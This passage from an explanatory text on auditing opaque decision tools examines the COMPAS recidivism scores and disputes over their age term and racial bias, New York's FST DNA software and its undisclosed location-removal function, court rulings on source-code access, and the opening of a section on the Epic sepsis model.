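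Such a trial could have revealed the asthma problem, but only after hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home. Caruana and colleagues report that the 1990s project did plan a clinical trial, but the researchers kept the neural networks out of it because they could not tell which patients the networks might endanger.

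## COMPAS: testing a published formula against the scores

Caruana's team could read its own models, and Obermeyer's team had the care-management tool's inputs and training target. The researchers who audited COMPAS, the criminal-justice score, had neither kind of access, but they could use several thousand scores to test part of a formula that the vendor had printed in a manual.

The company Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Courts, jails and probation offices use it when deciding on bail, sentences, parole and supervision. The full questionnaire has 137 items, drawn from official records and the person's own answers. Most items count towards "needs" scales, which describe problems such as drug use or unstable housing so that staff can plan treatment. Two scales predict recidivism,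 or reoffending, with a general score for any new offence and a violent score for offences against a person.

The software first computes a raw score, which can take any value. It then ranks that score against a reference population and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Agencies usually treat 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Someone in decile 4 scored higher than about 30% of the reference population, but a judge can't tell from this how likely people in decile 4 are to reoffend. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for agencies, reports AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 for the two scores.

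### The formula in the manual

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains the violent score to the staff who use it. The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With the letters a to e for the five weights, the formula is:

violent score = −a × age − b × age at first arrest + c × history of violence + d × vocation/education + e × history of noncompliance

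The guide writes every weight as w and gives none of their values. The last three inputs are subscales, which the software builds from groups of questionnaire items. History of noncompliance, for instance, covers offences and violations committed while on probation or parole. The minus signs mean that being older, or having been older at first arrest, lowers the score.

Age can outweigh a violent record. The guide describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33. He is in the top decile for history of violence but only in decile 3 for violent risk. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8 for violent risk.

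An auditor can test the formula even without knowing the weights. It multiplies age by a fixed number, so each extra year must lower the raw score by the same amount, whether the person is turning 20 or 60. In the rental leaflet example, a statement like this would be a claim about the rule.

### Looking at the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this claim with data from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained and published online the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. Rudin and her co-authors used the data on the 11,757 people assessed before trial and added court records to work out who had been on probation.

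Plotting the average score at each age would not have tested the formula, because other inputs change with age too. Suppose a score falls by 0.02 for each year of age and is 0.5 higher for anyone without a job, and that 60% of 20-year-olds and 20% of 40-year-olds are out of work. Between those ages the average score falls by 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from age and 0.2 from employment. An analyst with no employment data would conclude that each year lowers the score by 0.03. Comparing the lowest score at each age avoids this problem, because both scores belong to people with jobs. They differ by 0.4, which gives the correct 0.02 per year.

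Rudin and colleagues applied the same idea to COMPAS:

1. According to the guide, only the two age inputs lower the score. At any age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone with the minimum on every subscale.
2. A later first arrest also lowers the score, and the latest it can be is the person's current age. The lowest scorer is therefore someone whose first arrest has only just happened.
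3. For that person the two ages are equal and the subscales add nothing, so the formula shrinks to: lowest score = −(weight on age + weight on age at first arrest) × age.
4. This is a straight line. If every person is a dot on a chart of raw score against age, the bottom edge of the cloud should be straight.

The bottom edge was curved for both scores. To describe the curve, the researchers fitted connected line segments to the scores of people whose first arrest came at their current age and who scored zero on every subscale item in the data. There were 100 such people for the general score and 92 for the violent score.

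| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent | up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | over 48 | −0.026 |

The violent score matters more here because the guide prints its formula, and its edge bends more sharply. On the fitted segments, the raw violent score falls by 0.93 from age 20 to 30 but by only 0.26 from age 50 to 60. Under the printed formula, the two drops would be equal. For the general score, the guide describes the main factors in words, and Rudin and colleagues took the documentation to mean a linear model there too.

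### What the test assumes

The test works only if, for most ages, the data include at least one person who was first arrested at that age and has the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers could check this only partly, because they lacked many of the questionnaire items.

| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent score |
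| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent score |
| Vocation/education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

The empty rows are the main weakness. If everyone over 50 in the data had at least some trouble with work or schooling, the lowest scores at those ages would sit above the true line, and a straight lower edge would look curved.

Rudin and colleagues think this is unlikely. At many ages, several people (up to seven) share the lowest raw score, as expected if they had all reached the minimum. The edge is also smooth, whereas I would expect missing minimums to produce jumps, because most questionnaire items take only a few values.

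The researchers also checked whether the curve came from having more young people than old in the data, since extreme scores turn up more often in larger groups. They redrew the chart with at most 150 people at each age, and the curve hardly changed. For each score, they removed fewer than ten people who lay clearly below a preliminary curve and whose ages looked wrong. Removing points for being too low is slightly circular in a test of the lowest points, but removing so few could hardly have turned a straight edge into a smooth curve.

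Reconstructing the age term takes more assumptions than refuting the formula. To treat the curve as the real age term, Rudin and colleagues had to assume that the score is a sum of separate terms, one per input, and that only the age terms can be negative. They also assumed that the lowest score at each age belongs to someone who was first arrested at that age and scored zero on every subscale. They call their reconstruction a conjecture about one county, and only Northpointe could confirm it.

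### The weak link with criminal history

The researchers subtracted the age curve from each person's score and checked whether criminal history explained the remainder. For the general score, the remainder had no clean lower edge when plotted against prior charges, and flexible machine-learning models predicted it poorly from the criminal-history items. For the violent score, the remainder had a clear lower edge when plotted against history of violence, but that history seemed to contribute little. The researchers concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history, at least as their data captured it.

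This would be surprising for a tool that predicts crime, and it would raise the question of what the scores depend on instead. One item the researchers could not see is about how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage.

Rudin and colleagues listed several other explanations. Their records might be wrong or incomplete, they might have computed the subscales differently from the sheriff's office, or the office might compute scores inconsistently. They also said their models might have the wrong form, but thought this unlikely because the models were so flexible.

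Northpointe then pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) grouped all charges with the same date into one arrest and redrew the chart for the general score. The new chart had a somewhat clearer lower edge, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their data may therefore explain much of the weak link between criminal history and the score. The age result is more reliable, because they fitted the curve to people who had no criminal history to miscount.

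The original paper also lists people with long records and low violence scores, including one person in decile 1 with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges. Rudin and colleagues argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. That claim is too strong because, according to the guide, staff should expect some low scores among older people with violent records, and the researchers themselves had found that a history of violence adds little to the score. Data-entry errors do happen, but a low score is only a reason to check for them.

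### The vendor's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. In the passages that Rudin and colleagues quote, Jackson and Mendoza object that the researchers mistook "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. They write that the guide is for practitioners and that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" would be beyond its scope. A transformation is a calculation applied to an input before it is weighted, such as taking its logarithm.

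Rudin and colleagues answered that the description is an equation, and suggested what the correct one might look like:

violent score = −a × f(age) − b × g(age at first arrest) + the three subscale terms as before

Here f and g are curves known only to the vendor. The quoted reply contains no defence of the straight line, and the remark about transformations suggests that Rudin and colleagues were right about the curve. Northpointe argues that a manual can simplify. That is true, but this formula gives the wrong relationship, which is different from leaving out a detail. The error also persisted, since the equation that Rudin and colleagues took from the 2019 edition of equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* matches the one from 2012.

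Jackson and Mendoza had a better objection to a secondary test, though it does not affect the curved edge. To check that the age curve had captured all the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had compared models of the remainder with and without age, and found little difference. But both sets of models included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, so the models without age could still have used it indirectly. The researchers replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one.

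Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored does not have this access. They added that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcomed as a big change.

### ProPublica's assumption about age

One of the best-known outside audits of COMPAS probably contains a mistake. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), describes how the reporters compared the scores of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with what those people did over the next two years.

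Part of ProPublica's evidence was a difference in error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of White defendants. Northpointe objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these figures ignore the two groups' different base rates, and said that the scores are equally accurate for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

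Much of this dispute was about which measure to use. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and looked at how they had been scored, as specificity does, while Northpointe grouped people by score and looked at whether they reoffended, as positive predictive value does. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with the same predictive value for both will generally have different sensitivity or specificity for each. Both sides could therefore be right about their own figures.

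ProPublica also claimed that race helped drive the score. Its reporters used logistic regression to estimate how much race affected the chance of a medium or high general score, after controlling for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Being Black multiplied the odds by about 1.6, and they reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

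To control for age, ProPublica sorted people into three groups, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The regression assumes that age has the same effect on the scores of everyone in a group. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, which puts both medians in the middle group. But on the fitted curve, a 27-year-old's general score is about 0.34 higher than a 33-year-old's because of age alone. The regression can't adjust for age differences within a group, so its estimate of the effect of race can include some of this difference.

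Rudin and colleagues removed the age curve and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For the general score, their best model had a typical error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. For the violent score, the errors were 0.452 and 0.443. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They also tested a rule that uses only age, predicting an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones. COMPAS had a larger gap, but the result shows that a gap can arise even when a rule doesn't use race.

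These results undermine ProPublica's regression, but they do not show that race has no effect on the scores. Rudin and colleagues had no data for any of the items on work and education, and their conclusion depends on a reconstructed age curve that only the vendor could confirm. An earlier version of their paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), also wrongly said that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The published version correctly describes ProPublica's three age groups.

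### Other attempts to reconstruct the score

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, analyzed 4,020 cases from the same county's data to measure how much of the variation in violent scores each factor can explain. They used adjusted R², a standard measure that is 0% if a factor does nothing to predict the score and 100% if it predicts the score perfectly.

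| Factors in the model | Share of variation in the violent score explained |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | about 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors studied | 72% |

Age added 48 percentage points even after every other factor was accounted for, while no other factor added more than five. Age mattered less for the general score, where it explained 27% on its own.

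These percentages do not measure the weight on age in the formula. For example, Stevenson and Slobogin had no data on employment, and younger defendants are probably more likely to be out of work, so some of the 57% could be due to employment, as in the invented score above. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is reasonable for studying who gets high scores, but an auditor testing the printed formula needs to separate the effect of age from that of employment.

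Rudin and colleagues make the same criticism. Their other complaint, that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models, is misleading, because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, so their model could fit an age curve of any shape.

In 2018, Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and two colleagues trained a readable additive model, the kind Caruana had used for pneumonia, to imitate the COMPAS scores. Rudin and colleagues think this was probably the right type of model, but it also lacked the questionnaire answers. A model like this can use age in place of a missing answer and still predict the scores well, much as equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. The lowest-score method avoids this problem if its assumptions hold, but it recovers only one part of the formula.

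### Comparing COMPAS with two inputs

An auditor can also test whether a complicated tool predicts better than a very simple one, without knowing how the complicated tool works. She fits a simple model, called the baseline, to the same cases and compares the results. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did this in 2018 with the Broward County data. A model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%. Online volunteers who read seven facts about each defendant did about as well.

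The vendor, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid's study in that journal had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Equivant said that the risk assessment uses six and that most of the other items measure needs. The objection is fair, although the number depends on what one calls an input. The printed formula for the violent score has five inputs, but by Rudin and colleagues' count, those five draw on as many as 26 questionnaire items.

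The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their model on the same people, which can make a model look better than it is. They had actually fitted it repeatedly to a random 80% of the defendants and tested it on the other 20%. But equivant was right that the model had no external validation, because all the defendants came from one county. Anyone who wanted to use the two-input model elsewhere would have to test it there first.

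The company took the similar accuracy as good news, because it confirmed that COMPAS predicts well and meets an "increasingly accepted" AUROC standard of 0.70. But the purpose of a baseline is to test whether the more complicated tool's extra inputs make it more accurate, and here they don't, even if both tools are valid. The needs items may be worth collecting for treatment planning, but showing this requires separate evidence.

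An even simpler baseline is to predict that nobody will reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's two-year data. Among people with less than two years of records, ProPublica had kept those who reoffended but dropped those who had not. This inflated the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. At the corrected rate, always predicting "no" would be right about 64% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS, whose own accuracy was little affected by the error, according to Barenstein. COMPAS's 65% accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the tool. As with Finley's tornadoes, this does not make the score worthless, since COMPAS ranks people better than chance and the baseline does not rank them at all.

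### What State v. Loomis left secret

A Wisconsin judge considered a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued that this violated his right to due process. According to Stevenson and Slobogin, he made three arguments: he could not challenge the score's scientific validity because the algorithm was secret, the score relied on data about groups and not on him as an individual, and it took gender into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three and upheld the sentence.

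The court did bar judges from treating the score as decisive, and it required any presentence report containing one to include a written warning about its limitations. As Rudin and colleagues quote it, the warning includes a statement that the vendor has relied on trade secrecy to withhold "how factors are weighed or how risk scores are determined". The vendor can therefore keep the weights and any transformations secret, though the report must disclose that the method is being withheld. Loomis did not get the kind of access that later let a defence expert read the source code of New York's DNA software.

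The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, commenting on the work of Rudin and colleagues, finds it ironic that the court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, when a judge understands how the software calculated it no better than the defence does. This matters because the score depends partly on age. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for what they do, but in COMPAS being young raises the predicted risk of crime. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that a judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character, without realising how much of the score comes from being young.

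Secrecy also makes errors hard to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained a mistake. He found the mistake afterwards, but Rudin and colleagues report that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. To show this, he would have needed the formula, or the right to have the score recalculated with the correct answer.

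### COMPAS today

COMPAS is still in use. Severson's draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (January 2026), describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, with users in hundreds of jurisdictions. The New Mexico jail in the report uses COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to help decide how securely to house each person. Staff overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases.

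The report covers 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024. It tests whether COMPAS predicts misconduct inside the jail, not reoffending after release, so its results are not evidence that the two recidivism scores are accurate. Jackson and Mendoza, who replied to Rudin and colleagues for Northpointe, carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020.

Little seems to have changed regarding the formula. According to Severson, Northpointe has published which variables enter each risk scale and the general structure of the scoring, but the weights remain proprietary.

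## New York's DNA software: reading the source code

The researchers who tested the COMPAS formula had only scores to work from, but defence experts in New York were able to examine a tool's source code. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city's crime laboratory to hand over the code for its DNA software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The experts found a step that the laboratory had left out of its publications and sworn testimony. Once the code became public, other researchers could measure how much the step mattered.

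### What FST calculated

DNA on a gun or a door handle often comes from several people. Laboratories examine it at a fixed set of locations on the chromosomes (15 for FST) where people differ. At each location, everyone inherits one variant, called an allele, from each parent. If a sample comes from one person, an analyst can compare its alleles directly with a suspect's. A mixture may show five or six alleles at one location, with nothing to indicate who left which. Small samples are even harder to interpret because some alleles go undetected and stray ones appear.

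FST belongs to a family of programs, known as probabilistic genotyping software, that deal with this statistically. Their output is a likelihood ratio, which Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, define as follows:

likelihood ratio = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA result. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, that the mixture includes the defendant's DNA, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis, that it comes entirely from other people. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The program calculates a ratio for each location and multiplies them all together, on the assumption that the locations are statistically independent. FST did this four times, using allele frequencies from four reference populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest result as a precaution in the defendant's favour.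 It also attached a label:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the prosecution's hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Strong |
| Over 1,000 | Very strong |

The judge's order came in the case of Kevin Johnson, whom police arrested after finding two guns in his ex-girlfriend's flat. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. ProPublica described the first gun as 156 times more likely than not to carry Johnson's DNA, which is a common mistake. The ratio measures how much more probable the DNA result is if he contributed than if he didn't, so the chance that he did also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence made the odds 1,000 to 1 against his having contributed, a ratio of 156 would raise the probability to only about 13%.

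A likelihood ratio is hard to check because nobody knows the correct value. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program gives the real contributors ratios above 1 and everyone else ratios below 1. But it can't tell whether a contributor's ratio should have been 50 or 5,000, since that depends on what the program assumes about missing alleles, stray alleles and much else. An error rate from such a test therefore measures only how often ratios fall on the wrong side of 1, while juries also hear how large the ratio is. Matthews and colleagues conclude that confidence in such a program has to come from the suitability of its model and the quality of its software.

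### A change after the validation study

The laboratory tested FST on 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people. It compared each mixture with the known contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed to it, making more than 500,000 comparisons. In October 2010, a scientific subcommittee of the state's forensic commission recommended approving FST. According to ProPublica, the vote was unanimous and the members had not had access to the source code.

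The laboratory began using FST on cases in April 2011 and almost immediately took it offline. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*, a New Jersey appeals court ruling, Geiger (2022) recounts testimony by Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, that this was because FST had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities are never negative. Programmers rewrote part of the software, and the laboratory ran what it called a performance check but did not repeat the validation study. Matthews and colleagues report that FST was back in June, while ProPublica reports that an affidavit by Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, dates its return to casework to July.

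The laboratory did not tell the state commission about the change. In 2012 it published a peer-reviewed article on the validation. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) notes that the laboratory submitted the article after the change, but that the article mentioned neither the fault nor the repair. Readers would have learned how well an earlier version of FST performed. In terms of the rental leaflet, the description of the rule might once have been correct, but the claim about which version was running had become false.

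The laboratory used FST to produce evidence in about 1,350 cases before retiring it at the start of 2017. Some 50 other jurisdictions sent samples to New York for testing. For more than five years the laboratory refused defence requests to examine the program, even under a court order that would have kept it confidential. Judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order disclosure, in Johnson's case. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who later co-wrote the declaration with Matthews, was one of the reviewers. Caproni at first barred him from discussing what he had read, but she lifted that restriction in October 2017 after a motion by ProPublica, which then published the code.

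### The function that removed locations

The undisclosed step is a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, about a page long. It works like this:

1. For each location, list the alleles that appeared in any of the repeated tests on the evidence.
2. Add up how common those alleles are in each of the four reference populations.
3. If the total is 97% or more in any one population, delete the location from the evidence and from every profile in the comparison.

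FST then calculated all four ratios from whatever was left, and nothing in the results told the analyst that it had deleted anything.

The frequencies of different alleles at one location should never add up to more than 100%, but they sometimes did. Matthews and colleagues suggest several causes, such as contamination or the minimum frequencies that laboratories assign to rare alleles. Such totals could also explain the negative ratio. A program can calculate the combined frequency of all unobserved alleles by subtracting the total from 1, so a total of 1.02 would give −0.02. However, O'Connor attributed the problem to unrelated maintenance.

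Deleting a location can hurt a defendant. Suppose a case has only three locations, with ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1. The first two are evidence that the defendant contributed DNA, and the third is evidence against it.

- With all three locations: 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5, or "limited" support for the prosecution.
- With the third location deleted: 10 × 5 = 50, or "moderate" support.

The evidence against the defendant appears ten times as strong, and the label changes too. A location that meets the 97% test can easily help the defence. If the alleles in the evidence have a combined frequency of 97%, about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) have no other alleles there. A defendant who has another allele is among the roughly 6% who don't fit, and the function discards that fact. It can also discard a location that counts against the defendant, because the test doesn't use the ratio.

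### Running FST with and without the function

Adams had shown that the function could remove evidence helpful to the defence. To find out how often it changed the results, Matthews and colleagues ran two copies of the published code, one with the function switched off, on the laboratory's 439 mixtures. The laboratory had never published these data, but it had handed over a printed copy during a 2012 court case, and defence lawyers had scanned and partly transcribed it.

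The function deleted at least one location in 104 of the 439 validation mixtures, or 23.7%.

The researchers first made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their real contributors. The function changed the label in 36 of them, making the evidence against the contributor look weaker in 24 and stronger in 12.

To simulate innocent defendants, the researchers compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. They report that the function pushed these people's ratios towards false inclusion, a result that wrongly supports the prosecution. They base this finding on their charts of the raw ratios. The labels in the paper's appendix, which use only the lowest of the four ratios, are more mixed.

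| Result for people who had not contributed | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (correct) | 27,976 | 27,977 |
| Exactly 1 (inconclusive) | 1 | 0 |
| Limited support for the prosecution | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate support | 4 | 7 |
| Strong support | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong support | 1 | 1 |

There were 23 false inclusions (0.08%) whether the function was on or off. Five comparisons became false inclusions when the function was on, one of which had a ratio of exactly 1 with it off. Five others stopped being false inclusions according to the appendix, or four according to the paper's main text. Of all the label changes, 73 were away from the prosecution's hypothesis and 43 were towards it, but false inclusions labelled "moderate" or stronger rose from five to nine.

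Matthews and colleagues point out that 0.08% is higher than the 0.03% in the laboratory's validation study. The function can't be the reason, because the rate is the same without it. The 40 mixtures were probably harder than average.

The drift in the raw ratios is still believable. For someone who did not contribute DNA to the sample, the typical location counts against the prosecution, so deleting locations tends to raise the total towards 1. Most of these totals are so far below 1 that the change doesn't matter. The experiment gives little reason to think that the function increased the number of innocent people whom FST implicated. But it does show that the function changed which innocent people were implicated, and a defendant in an affected case had no way to find out.

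The experiment has two other weaknesses. The laboratory never released the code it had originally validated, so the copy with the function switched off only approximates it. Several of the researchers, including Adams, also work for the defence in criminal cases. However, their paper does include the figures that weaken its main finding.

The laboratory has consistently defended FST. In June 2017, Lien said that "this modification did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need to go to the state commission. The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic. That December, the subcommittee that had approved FST reviewed the complaints and more than 1,700 pages of documents. It agreed that the performance checks had been adequate and that no new validation was needed.

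Lien's statement is hard to accept because the published method used all 15 locations, while the running program sometimes used fewer. That changes the method, even if the average effect is small. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tried to disadvantage defendants. They blame a careless repair and a system that gave the laboratory no incentive to disclose it.

### How to review source code

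In a source-code review, the auditor first collects everything the maker has said about how the program works, in manuals, articles, applications for approval and testimony. She turns these statements into specific claims, such as "the ratio uses all 15 locations", and then looks for places where the code does something different.

She doesn't have to read every line. Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele, a commercial competitor of FST, estimated that reviewing its 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years, at ten lines an hour. Adams and Matthews give a more usual speed of about 200 lines an hour, which would bring the total down to 850 hours, and they add that reviewers of large programs don't read straight through anyway. They describe two kinds of inspection:

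- Static inspection examines the code without running it. Besides reading, the auditor uses tools that detect common errors and measure how complicated each part is.
- Dynamic inspection runs the program one step at a time on a real case, so that she can watch each quantity change. In FST, she would see the list of locations get shorter.

Both require a copy of the code that she can build into a working program, on a computer where she can install her own tools. She also needs the records of changes and faults, because the version the maker tested may not be the one in use.

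When an auditor finds a discrepancy, she disables the code responsible and runs both versions on the same cases, as Matthews and colleagues did with FST. If they had only read the code, one side could have kept saying that the discrepancy might matter and the other that it was stylistic. Running both versions produced results that each side had to address, including the inconvenient one that the number of false inclusions had not changed.

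Someone with a working copy of FST might have found the function without the code. A tester could erase one location from a case and see whether the ratio changed. If it stayed the same in case after case, she would suspect that the program was ignoring that location. But she would have to think of trying this, whereas the experts could see from the code where to look. Defendants did not have a working copy either.

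This method works because programmers wrote FST's rules by hand. The 97% threshold, for example, is a number on a particular line. In a model that learns from data, the code mostly describes how to train the model and how to multiply the inputs by its weights. The model's behaviour depends on the values of those weights, and there may be millions of them. Someone reviewing the code for the 1990s pneumonia networks would have found nothing about asthma. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' kidney-injury models could have identical code and still make different mistakes.

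Code review is still useful for the ordinary software that selects a learned model's inputs, fills in missing values and applies the threshold. That software could silently discard data, as FST did. An auditor can still run two versions of a learned model on the same cases, though she can't read the model to find out why their results differ.

### Court rulings on access to the code

American courts decide whether to admit scientific evidence under one of two tests, each named after a case. Under *Frye*, the judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Under *Daubert*, which federal courts use, the judge decides whether the method is reliable enough, and general acceptance is only one consideration.

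Once higher courts looked closely at FST under *Frye*, they ruled that trial judges had been wrong to admit its results. In 2020 New York's highest court held, in *People v. Williams*, that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing. It called the fact that FST's only developer was also its only user "an invitation to bias". In *Rochat*, FST had linked a murder victim's DNA to a kitchen sink with a ratio of 71.2 million. Geiger wrote that the laboratory's own validation and the subcommittee's approval did not establish general acceptance. The court also rejected the laboratory's technique for testing very small samples, reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

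FST then became an argument for opening other programs to inspection. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine TrueAllele's source code, fault reports and records of changes, under an order that protects the vendor's secrets. The judges overstated the evidence when they said that the review of FST had shown it to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated". The review did find a departure from the published method, but the later figures are mixed, and the laboratory says it replaced FST because the FBI had changed its standards.

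A few weeks later, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), a federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered access to TrueAllele. The vendor, Cybergenetics, had told the court it was unwilling to disclose the code. In both cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*, the defence was first offered a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. The lawyers eventually won the right to an electronic copy that their experts could run.

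These victories are exceptions. Cybergenetics keeps a list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, which covers 24 state cases and leaves out federal ones such as *Ellis*. The list shows only two orders for access that no higher court overturned, in *Pickett* and a Virginia case. In the most recent entry, from February 2026, a Georgia court refused access.

STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York, leaves less to dispute because its owners let defence experts inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement. A judge in Washington, DC, refused to compel disclosure for that reason, according to the vendor's PR Newswire release, *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019). The vendor also says that a California appeals court rejected the complaint that STRmix is a "black box". Adams and Matthews report that the program's developers had disclosed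 14 coding faults affecting likelihood ratios by January 2021. The developers have also objected that several briefs in *Pickett* described the program incorrectly (STRmix, 2021).

The most important recent ruling, by a federal appeals court in March 2026, went against disclosure. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a gun case in which TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion, Bove (2026) wrote for the court that the evidence was admissible under *Daubert* and that the defence did not need the source code to test it. The defence had the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios.

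Johnson's lawyers had nothing like this before the 2016 order. An accurate log would probably have led them to FST's repair. Agreement among independent programs is some evidence that the size of a ratio is reasonable, although the programs may share assumptions. Bove also noted that one of the experts who had inspected TrueAllele's code in *Ellis* testified for Anderson but did not link any specific fault in the code to the defence's claims about errors. That expert had wanted more access than he got.

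The opinion is weakest where it treats source code as merely the algorithm written out for a computer. The problem with FST was that its code differed from the published algorithm. A log helps only if the vendor fills it in properly. Adams found the word "bug" 101 times in a 46-page log for one component of TrueAllele, but no formal description of how anyone had detected or removed the faults.

*Anderson* does not rule out source-code reviews in future federal cases. Bove wrote that *Daubert* is not a way to get documents from the other side, and pointed to the separate rules on what prosecutors must disclose. The order in *Ellis* came from a dispute over a subpoena, and because Ellis pleaded guilty, the appeals court never decided whether the order was correct.

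## The Epic sepsis model: recomputing the vendor's figure

Defendants in New York fought for years to see how FST worked, whereas Epic Systems says that administrators at hospitals using its Epic Sepsis Model can look up the full formula. But the formula doesn't show whether the warnings reach doctors early enough to be useful, so researchers compared the time of each score with when doctors acted.

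Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early symptoms have many other possible causes. Epic's record-keeping software covers 54% of American patients, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The sepsis model runs inside that software. It gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

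The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it uses 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, past visits and medication orders. She said that such tools save lives "by providing early warning of a patient who might need intervention". She was therefore also claiming that the model identifies patients before staff would otherwise have acted.

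### The figure from Michigan

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the first independent validation, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.63. They used 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's development data. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, and the published counts give this table:

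| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
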